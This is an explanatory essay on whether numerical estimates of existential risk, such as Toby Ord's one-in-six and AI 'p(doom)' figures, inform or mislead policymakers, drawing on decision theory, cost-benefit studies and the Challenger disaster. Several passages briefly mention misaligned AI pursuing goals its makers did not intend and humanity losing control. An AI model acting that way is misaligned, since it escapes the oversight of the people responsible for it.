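# Do probability estimates of existential risk help decision-makers or mislead them?

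## What a probability of existential catastrophe is, and why it is disputed

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Existential risk is the possibility of such an event, and for some decades a small number of philosophers, physicists and forecasters have tried to estimate its probability. Governments, charitable funders and AI companies now hear these estimates regularly. Some researchers think nobody can set priorities sensibly without them. Others think they are guesses that mislead people who rely on them, and a third group doubts that they make much difference to what anyone should do.

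The best-known figure is Toby Ord's. In *The Precipice* (2020) Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. Behind that total stand separate estimates for each hazard:

| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
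| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks, such as a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 |
| All together | 1 in 6 |

Nearly all of the total comes from the four rows above the last line, which cover hazards with no long record. Hazards whose past occurrences scientists can count, such as impacts and eruptions, add almost nothing. Ord calculated his 1 in 10 for AI by multiplying two judgements, a 50% chance that someone builds a system more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

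In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord called the figures in his table his own subjective estimates. He gave numbers because it seemed "almost irresponsible" to call a risk serious for a whole book without telling readers whether he meant one in a million or something far larger. He guessed one in three for a world that carries on as it is, then halved it to one in six because he expects people to respond as the dangers become obvious.

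Ord's caption to the table warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Rounding to the nearest power of ten already allows an error of about that size (√10 is roughly 3.2), so he was in effect claiming that the order of magnitude was right. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a researcher posting as MichaelA (2020) found even that claim surprisingly confident for such a subject. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen, but that none of his numbers had moved far.

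Andrew Leigh, a minister in Australia's Treasury portfolio, used Ord's one-in-six estimate in two ways in a public lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He cited it to persuade economists that they had neglected the subject. He also used its breakdown to choose his case studies, since AI and engineered pandemics together make up about three-quarters of Ord's total. He did not use it to set a budget. The annual chance of a house fire, about 1 in 300, comes from long runs of data, and Leigh noted that a government can use it to decide the size of its fire service, but he made no similar claim about extinction.

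Leigh also changed what the number referred to. He defined extinction as the complete loss of the species, with "no recovery, no second act", and put its odds at one in six, but Ord's figure covers more than extinction. Later in the lecture Leigh correctly applied the figure to "existential catastrophe", though an earlier article of his for the Lowy Institute had also presented it as the chance of a "species-ending event". One of Ord's interviewers made a similar mistake, introducing the table as a list of chances of human extinction.

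### What the number is a probability of

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a dystopia without escape. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why extinction alone is a poor definition. Every species eventually goes extinct, so the concern must be premature extinction. A purely biological definition would also count humans' gradual evolution into an equally intelligent and sentient species as a catastrophe. Greaves therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Even this leaves out outcomes that could be about as bad, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime.

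An estimate depends heavily on which outcome the author counts as a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of an all-out nuclear war this century is 20%, the chance that such a war brings down civilisation is 25%, and the chance that civilisation then never recovers is 2%. The probability of "nuclear catastrophe" is then 1 in 5 if the term means the war itself, 1 in 20 if it means the collapse of civilisation, and 1 in 1,000 if it means permanent collapse. (These figures are invented for illustration, and chosen so that the last result matches Ord's estimate.) The probability of extinction would be lower still. Three people could therefore agree on every fact about nuclear war and publish estimates that differ by a factor of 200.

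Published estimates do not all refer to the same outcome. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected estimates and found some for extinction, some for civilisational collapse or a global catastrophe, and some with no specified severity.

The word "permanent" also makes it hard to tell when an existential catastrophe has happened. Greaves points out that people living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain they had witnessed one, because the regime might yet fall. Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come well before the deaths. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that even survivors might not know whether a forecast had come true.

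### Two kinds of probability

Probability can be interpreted as a frequency or as a degree of belief. An insurer calculates the frequency of house fires by dividing the number of fires by the number of houses. A degree of belief, or subjective probability, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone expects an event, whether or not anyone has counted similar ones. Beard and colleagues note that subjective probabilities dominate the study of existential risk. This is more or less unavoidable, since no one can observe a series of human extinctions.

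Frequencies still help with some estimates. Astronomers put the chance of an asteroid ten kilometres across hitting the Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. They believe they have found all four objects of that size in near-Earth orbits, and none is on course to hit in the next hundred years, so Ord puts the current risk at no more than a hundredth of the average. But whether humanity would survive such an impact is a matter of judgement, so even the best-measured risk in the table is partly opinion.

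Humanity's survival is also evidence about natural extinction risk. Homo sapiens has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, which is less than one in 500 million. Ord concludes that the natural risk must be well below 1% per century, and is probably under 1 in 2,000.

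That argument needs a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply its frequency. Past centuries work for supervolcanoes. They are less clearly suitable for natural pandemics, because modern people have both air travel and antibiotics, and Ord himself is unsure whether such changes raise or lower the risk overall. There may be no good class for AI. One could count previous inventions, none of which ended humanity, or species that met a more intelligent competitor, many of which fared badly. The estimate depends on which class one chooses, and the data don't settle that choice.

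### What an ideally rational minister would do

In decision theory, an ideal decision-maker compares actions by their expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Later sections compare real decision-makers with this ideal.

If a programme cost 10 billion dollars and removed one-thousandth of the risk from engineered pandemics, it would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 30,000 at Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and we ignore future generations, the programme would save about 267,000 lives in expectation, at 37,500 dollars each, which is cheap by the standards of public health in rich countries. If the risk is instead 1 in 3 million, the same programme would save fewer than three lives in expectation, at 3.75 billion dollars each.

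So the level of risk can matter a great deal. But the calculation also needs a figure for how much of the risk the programme would remove, and Ord's table does not include one. A minister cannot work out the benefit of a particular measure from the one-in-six estimate alone.

The ideal user also revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weighs an earlier probability (the prior) by how well each hypothesis predicted the new evidence. Start from Ord's 10% for AI. Suppose that over the next decade engineers repeatedly fail to control advanced systems, and that the user would have given such failures a 60% chance in a world heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance in a world that is not. The new probability is

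0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25.

A sceptic who started at 1 in 1,000 and read the evidence in the same way would arrive at only about 0.3%. Beard and colleagues observe that in most sciences the choice of prior hardly matters, because evidence keeps arriving and eventually outweighs it. Evidence about existential risk is scarce, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Ord is less concerned about smaller gaps, and wrote in the book that 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 are not so far apart. The arithmetic supports him, since evidence eleven times more likely under catastrophe than without it is enough to move a person from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

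Finally, when the ideal user must choose today, she treats a 10% based on a philosopher's judgement exactly like a 10% based on a century of records. The only difference is that she would pay more to have somebody investigate the philosopher's figure. Many people find this equal treatment the hardest part of the theory to accept.

### How the dispute arose

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the heat of the bomb might ignite the hydrogen in water and burn off the oceans. They thought this unlikely, but many feared that their calculations had missed something. Wiblin and colleagues write that, as far as anyone knows, nobody told the US President about the risk.

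Asteroids are a more encouraging case, because people could act on the probabilities and improve them by searching further. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that impacts cause craters, and in 1980 Luis Alvarez and his son Walter proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. Congress then backed a search. Astronomers have now found about 95% of the estimated 920 near-Earth asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, and Ord suggests that comets may deserve more attention next.

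Estimates of humanity's total risk came later and rested on much less evidence. The cosmologist Martin Rees wrote about the odds of Russian roulette in *Our Final Century* (2003), according to Oxford Alumni's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*. MichaelA found the overall estimate from an informal 2008 survey somewhat more pessimistic than Ord's, which is odd because the respondents were judging a narrower event (extinction) over a slightly shorter period.

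By 2019 there were enough such estimates for academics to debate the practice of producing them. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed the methods and called for better ones, while Seth Baum, a risk researcher, replied that people can make many decisions without such estimates.

The dispute reached a wider public through AI. "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom, is an informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. It remained insider shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and two founders of modern AI research, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of the danger. Journalists started asking prominent people for their estimates. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave less than 0.01%, and the computer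 scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave at least 99.9%.

That spread arises partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they answer different questions, so a minister who asks for p(doom) could honestly be given any of several figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put about 50% on humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, a figure that assumes somebody builds it. He gave about 20% for mass death, including extinction. Hinton has given two figures for p(doom): over 50% on his own reading of the arguments, and 10 to 20% once he allows for the views of people who disagree with him.

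Ord reports that one British prime minister quoted *The Precipice* at the United Nations and another convened a summit with an explicit focus on existential risk from AI. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of such risks are too unreliable to guide policy.

### Three questions in one

The dispute mixes three questions that can have different answers: whether the estimates are informative, whether decisions require them, and whether people use them well.

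An estimate is informative if people who learn it have good reason to move their own estimates towards it. MichaelA moved towards Ord's figures, reasoning that Ord is clever and had thought about the matter for far longer. The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, which means that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Nobody can run that test on catastrophes that happen once at most. A commenter on MichaelA's post suggested testing people on other events instead and hoping that the skill carries over.

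Only some decisions need a probability estimate. The pandemic programme above is well worth funding if the risk is 1 in 30 but a waste of money if it is 1 in 3 million, so whoever approves it needs at least a rough idea of the risk. Ord thinks that a 1 in 100 risk from AI would be a global priority, just as a 1 in 10 risk would. If he is right, a government deciding only whether to take AI risk seriously does not need to know which figure is correct, and it loses little if both are somewhat wrong.

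Even a perfect estimate would not determine how people use it, which depends on psychology and institutions. Leigh took a figure for one event and applied it to another. Other readers may forget the time period, or hear "one in six" and think of a die roll, whose odds are well understood. MichaelA worried that readers would anchor on Ord's table, staying too close to the first numbers they saw. He was still glad that the table had been published, because it let people find out where they disagreed with Ord.

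## The case that decision-makers need numbers

A minister who refuses to estimate the risk of an engineered pandemic must still decide how much to spend on preventing one. If she spends nothing, she acts as if the risk were very small, or as if nobody could reduce it. Defenders of probability estimates think she already has a rough opinion about the odds, and that leaving it unstated only makes it harder for others to find any mistake in it.

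### What a choice reveals about the odds

The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines that several space agencies hire a team to judge whether people can land on Mars by 2050. The team has no statistical model, but it finds fatal flaws in all the planned rockets, and its leader reports that a landing is very unlikely. Nobody would object to that, but reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 is also very unlikely, so her clients will ask how unlikely she means. Alexander thinks she should say 5% rather than invent more grades of unlikelihood and explain each one, since some agencies would act differently at 5% than at 25%.

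Critics reply that a percentage suggests knowledge nobody has. Alexander answers with three coins. The first is fair, and the second is biased, but you don't know which way. The third may be something other than a coin, such as an election in which he has labelled one side "heads" without telling you which. Your chance of heads is 50% each time, although you know far more about the fair coin than about the election. On this view, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone can ask separately how much evidence supports it.

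Alexander then applies the same idea to AI, less convincingly. He argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd are drawing on things they do know, such as the fact that most technologies destroy nothing. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, by the hosts of the podcast Increments, attacks this use of 50%. A good reason to resist it is that "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not" lack the symmetry of the two sides in the election example, where you have no idea which side got the label. A person who divided the future into three outcomes (AI destroys the world, transforms it, or changes little) could argue in the same way for one third, so ignorance alone doesn't determine a number. Still, nobody is that ignorant about AI, so Alexander's main argument doesn't need the 50% claim.

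Many defenders of estimates argue that everyone who acts has an opinion about the probability of harm, and that the action reveals it. Suppose a homeowner can insure a $400,000 house for $2,000 a year, any fire would destroy the whole house, and she cares only about her average costs. Her choice reveals only a limit on her probability. If she buys the policy, she must put the chance of a fire in a given year at 1 in 200 or more. If she declines, she must put it lower, but her refusal doesn't show whether she would say 1 in 300 or one in a million.

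Ministers' decisions are harder to interpret than homeowners'. A minister who rejects a pandemic programme may think a pandemic is unlikely, doubt that the programme would work, or expect voters not to care. Observers can't infer how likely she thinks a pandemic is unless they already know her views on everything else that affected the decision.

Some philosophers go further and say that often there is no exact figure to reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes their model, which replaces the single probability with a set of them. The lowest and highest probabilities in the set give a range, and the person updates each probability separately when evidence arrives. Suppose someone's range for an AI catastrophe runs from 0.1% to 10%, and she then sees evidence that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Her new range runs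 from 0.3% to 25%. Both ends have risen, but the top is still about 83 times the bottom, compared with 100 times before.

*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives an example that seems to favour this model. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then more toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste looks arbitrary, and Elga quotes the philosopher Scott Sturgeon, who holds that fuzzy evidence "warrants at best a fuzzy attitude".

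Elga nevertheless argues for exact numbers, using two bets on the same uncertain claim. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, so a person who knows that both offers are coming should not turn both down. If she has an exact probability, she will always accept at least one, because A is worth taking whenever the probability is below 60%, and B whenever it is above 40%. But if her probability is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. If her rule for such cases allows her to refuse, she may refuse both and miss out on a sure $5. She could adopt a rule that makes her take B because she refused A, but then her choice would depend on a bet that can no longer affect her winnings. Elga concludes that no rule for acting on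 a range works. He does allow two people with the same evidence to hold different numbers, as long as each number is exact.

Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Elga's example is at least a useful warning for governments, which make many decisions about the same hazard. An official who judges each proposal alone, and rejects it because some probability in her range counts against it, may end up with a set of refusals she would never have chosen together.

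So the simplest version of the argument fails, because a choice need not imply one exact probability. But this does little to justify a minister who would rather give no figures at all, since a range of probabilities still consists of figures.

Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, proposes doing without probability estimates entirely. People should instead suggest possible actions, criticise them as hard as the importance of the decision warrants, and choose the one that best survives. This works well when criticism shows that a proposal cannot succeed, but less well when two sound proposals compete for the same money. One of the main criticisms of either will be that its hazard is too unlikely to deserve the funds, which is a claim about probability.

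### Choosing between risks

Beard, Rowe and Fox hold that setting priorities requires quantifying risks. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Probabilities, prioritization and Bayesian mindset* disagreed. The commenter argued that a bill that would halve the odds of a disaster would do so whatever the original odds were, and that a politician who wants them halved does not need a figure like 27.45%.

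This is right if the bill costs next to nothing and doesn't compete with other bills. Otherwise the initial probability matters, as it did for the pandemic programme that was worth funding at 1 in 30 but not at 1 in 3 million. A politician choosing between two equally expensive bills, each of which would halve the odds of an equally bad disaster, needs to know only which disaster is more likely. But she needs a rough idea of how likely each one is to decide how large the whole budget should be.

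In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use estimated levels of risk to justify a specific US budget for prevention. They leave the value of future generations out of their main calculation because voters would not accept the sacrifices that a government might demand on behalf of everyone who could ever live. Instead, they apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for matters such as road safety.

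They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years, they use three of Ord's estimates: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The last is 50 times his estimate for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, because a war could kill billions without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe. Spread evenly across the decades, that is a 1.85% risk per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years would then be about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

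Next they list measures that might reduce the risk, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. The items they price total about $320 billion over a decade, so they assume a cost of less than $400 billion. They judge that the package would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which means at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

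To compare the lives a policy might save with its cost, decision-makers need to put a dollar value on lives. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they value one statistical life at $7 million, which is the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation uses.

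A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people would kill five-ninths of Americans if the deaths fell evenly. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save a little over 180,000 American lives in expectation (0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million). At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays all the costs now and gets all the benefit in ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate that US regulators use, reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above $400 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

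These assumptions are deliberately harsh, and Shulman and Thornley also give a version that they consider more realistic.

| | Cautious version | More realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |

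The risk estimates affect this calculation only through the cut of 0.1 points. The value of a life, the discount rate and the population don't depend on them, and the 17% doesn't appear in the final multiplication. The cut is plausible largely because it is only about 5% of the assumed risk. If the true risk were 0.185% per decade, a tenth of the assumed level, the package would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same cut. If the true risk were a hundredth of the assumed level, a cut of that size would be impossible because it would exceed the total risk.

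It is perhaps fairer to assume that the package removes a fixed share of whatever risk exists. The cautious version of the calculation then fails if the true risk is below about 1.15% per decade, while the more realistic version still passes at about 0.1%. Ord warned that his figures could easily be three times too high. An error that large would make the cautious version fail but not the more realistic one, so the calculation is less robust than its harsh assumptions make it look.

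Shulman and Thornley concede much of this. They say they don't have the space to defend the 0.1 points in full. They call the AI estimates "the most speculative", and without AI the estimated risk per decade falls from 1.85% to about 0.8%. They also accept that experts disagree about whether smoke from burning cities would cause a worldwide famine, which affects whether a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people. Shulman expects fewer deaths than one of the estimates they cite, but still billions.

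For pandemics, they add a second argument, in a footnote, that needs no forecast of an unprecedented event. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which implies a 1% chance each year. Cutting that chance by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures on their list would cost. Those measures account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion, so past pandemics are enough to justify most of the spending they propose. The disputed estimate for AI is needed to justify no more than $10 billion, and reducing the decade's risk by less than 0.002 percentage points would repay that.

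### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending one heart attack victim home would be much worse. Price was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He thinks the burden of proof lies with the people who want to set the risk aside, and that *Nature* had not assembled the expertise to meet it.

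Price uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough guide to acceptable risk, and says the risk from species-threatening AI should be no higher. The comparison is loose, since airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and humanity might take the gamble with AI only once. But it shows how far apart the two sides of the public debate are. Yann LeCun puts the risk at less than 0.01%, which sounds dismissive, but 0.01% is a thousand times Price's limit.

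Price argues that decision-makers need probability estimates for AI even if nobody has objective ones. The example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold, but NASA officials objected and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Price points out that those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Probabilities in risk management are often "imprecise, contested", Price argues, and because doing nothing is also a choice, someone has to extract them from experts' qualitative judgements.

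The comparison makes the AI estimates look somewhat better founded than they are. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman described how the launch range's safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 a reasonable failure rate for mature rockets, and doubted that even great care could bring it down to 1 in 1,000. Shuttles had not been tested in such numbers, but the earlier rockets were a usable reference class, and AI has no comparable one.

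The engineers did not rely on a probability either. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that someone asked him to quantify his concerns during a conference call with NASA the evening before the launch, and he said he couldn't. In his account on the Online Ethics Center website, he recalls that NASA asked several times. His concerns were based on physical evidence. After the coldest previous launch, with the seals at about 53°F, he had found grease "just like coal" behind a seal that should have kept hot gas out. A seal had also leaked during a launch at 75°F, but less. His team therefore recommended not launching below 53°F, and the forecast for the next morning was 26°F.

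Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, at first supported that recommendation and then changed his mind. He told the commission that his team had slipped into trying to prove that the boosters would fail, when normally it had to prove that they were ready to fly. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Price describes this mistake about the burden of proof, and his example illustrates it very well. The example is less convincing as evidence that decision-makers need numbers, because the engineers reached the right recommendation without one, and the demand for a number weakened their position.

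A defender of numbers can answer that someone could have calculated a figure. A later statistical analysis of the 23 earlier launches estimated the chance of a catastrophic seal failure as at least 13% at the launch temperature of 31°F, and about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. It is hard to imagine the managers going ahead if Boisjoly had given them those two figures.

Price also considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can block any project by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. NASA's managers claimed a risk of 1 in 100,000 for a crew of seven. Applied mechanically, Price's rule would require a risk below about 1 in 100 trillion when 8 billion lives are at stake, to keep the expected number of deaths equally low, and no engineer could demonstrate that. Price calls the objection reasonable and says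 that people must rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He adds that the objection hardly matters for AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny", citing a 2021 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. His argument therefore depends on the kind of estimate in dispute, although the estimates could be a thousand or more times too high and still exceed his threshold. He wants people to take the risk seriously, but he doesn't say how much anyone should spend on it.

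### Stating a number so that others can correct it

NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, which was absurdly low. Feynman pointed out that at that rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Working engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. In one document, NASA had defended the managers' optimism on the grounds that crewed programmes used "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probability. Feynman asked why, in that case, the managers' figure was so far from the engineers' judgement. If the managers had said only that the shuttle was very safe, he would have had much less to criticise.

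The engineers were also too optimistic. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report on a retrospective NASA study that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was *Challenger*. That would make the engineers wrong by a factor of about ten and the managers by a factor of about 10,000. The study's figures are also estimates and may be too high, because at those odds NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss. But anyone can check and dispute these estimates because each party stated a figure.

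People can argue about estimates of existential risk in the same way. Ord's 10% for AI is the product of two separate estimates, so a critic can say which of them she rejects. Readers can also see when someone has moved from 10% to 20%, whereas someone who called the risk "a real possibility" last year can use the same phrase this year even if she now thinks it is twice as likely.

Alexander argues that a probability states the conclusion of someone's reasoning, though some people complain that it substitutes for reasoning. Hearing that Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% tells you what a well-informed person believes, much as you might learn that climatologists believe in global warming. Anyone who wants his reasons can read what he has written.

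For ordinary events, numerical forecasts have a further benefit, because people can grade them afterwards. They use a scoring rule, a formula that compares the stated probability with what happened, so they can't score a forecast that says only "unlikely". The best-known rule is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.0025, and one who gave it 25% scores 0.0625. If it does happen, they score about 0.90 and 0.56, so the forecaster who was more confident it wouldn't happen gets the worse score.

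Alexander gives the example of Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record. If they give a president a 17% chance of impeachment, he argues, 17% has properties that 38% doesn't. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil company that used their forecasts would do better over the years than one that picked numbers at random. He concludes that 17% deserves to be called "the chance" of impeachment, regardless of what philosophers say about the probability of one-off events.

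This argument is strong for impeachments but weak for extinction, because Samotsvety's 17% is backed by a long series of results and nobody can have such a series for the end of humanity. Alexander concedes that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about politics or Mars. Yet he sets his own 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100 next to his 17% for an impeachment and asks readers to treat both exactly like probability estimates. Readers can compare his 20% with other people's figures and ask him how he got it, but they have no results showing that acting on it would serve them better than acting on 2%.

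## The case that the numbers mislead

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted an estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. Shendruk (2026) complained in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the figure "sounds scientific" and gives authority to a claim with no data behind it. She then told readers that it meant a 10% chance by 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", and Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes the presenter's response, "Wow. Oh my god." *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Hinton also said "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

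The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such estimates, because nobody has shown that any of them is better than a guess. They republished the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction in which they call today's estimates "no more rigorous than the ones from 2024".

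### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, you would ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a trusted theory or her own judgement, and they find all three inadequate for estimating the risk of extinction from AI.

Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past cases. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers the insurer counts, which is accurate enough to run a business. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, observed that Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 looked unique, but could also be treated as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution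 and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether engineers can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, answered that many of the most serious risks have no clear reference class. She cites James Acton, who has written about forecasting nuclear war. Because the record contains only one wartime use of nuclear weapons and several near misses, he thinks predicting another use is about as hard as predicting the 2024 US election from the elections before 1804. Acton still wants forecasters to try, partly because doing so makes them ask how a particular event, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds. Hickman is right that governments can't confine themselves to risks with good statistics.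 But Acton's comparison gives little reason to think the resulting number would be accurate, so it supports her opponents' case about as much as hers.

A theory can replace past cases as the basis for a probability estimate if it describes the situation completely enough. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be exact because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts, and the only thing he doesn't know is which bust holds it.

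They accept estimates for asteroids for the same reason. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, then extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. They can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Asteroid impacts are a physical system, whereas the risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody knows how to model either. Some researchers estimate how much computing a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than the asteroid ones, and knowing the amount of computing would not help anyone estimate the risk of losing control.

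In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, the same two authors added a distinction between kinds of uncertainty. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, and the 2% reflected imprecise measurements. Better measurements later resolved the uncertainty. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects choices that nobody has made yet, so further observation would help less. The authors call a risk "speculative" if research might show that it is zero. They count both YR4 and catastrophic misalignment as speculative. In catastrophic misalignment, an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, with disastrous results.

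But a speculative number can still be useful. The 2% for YR4 was speculative in their sense and also a very good estimate, because astronomers knew how large their measurement errors were. Any government would have been foolish to ignore it. People who estimate the risk from AI don't know how large their errors are, and no planned measurement will settle the question.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who can't point to past cases or a theory has to ask people to trust her record, and they doubt that a record on other questions makes her reliable on existential risk. They would not believe someone with a fine record on elections who announced an alien landing. In a large forecasting tournament, participants' estimates differed by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons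 given for them and found only speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. They also calculate that it could take a hundred million scored forecasts to identify someone who habitually overstates tiny risks.

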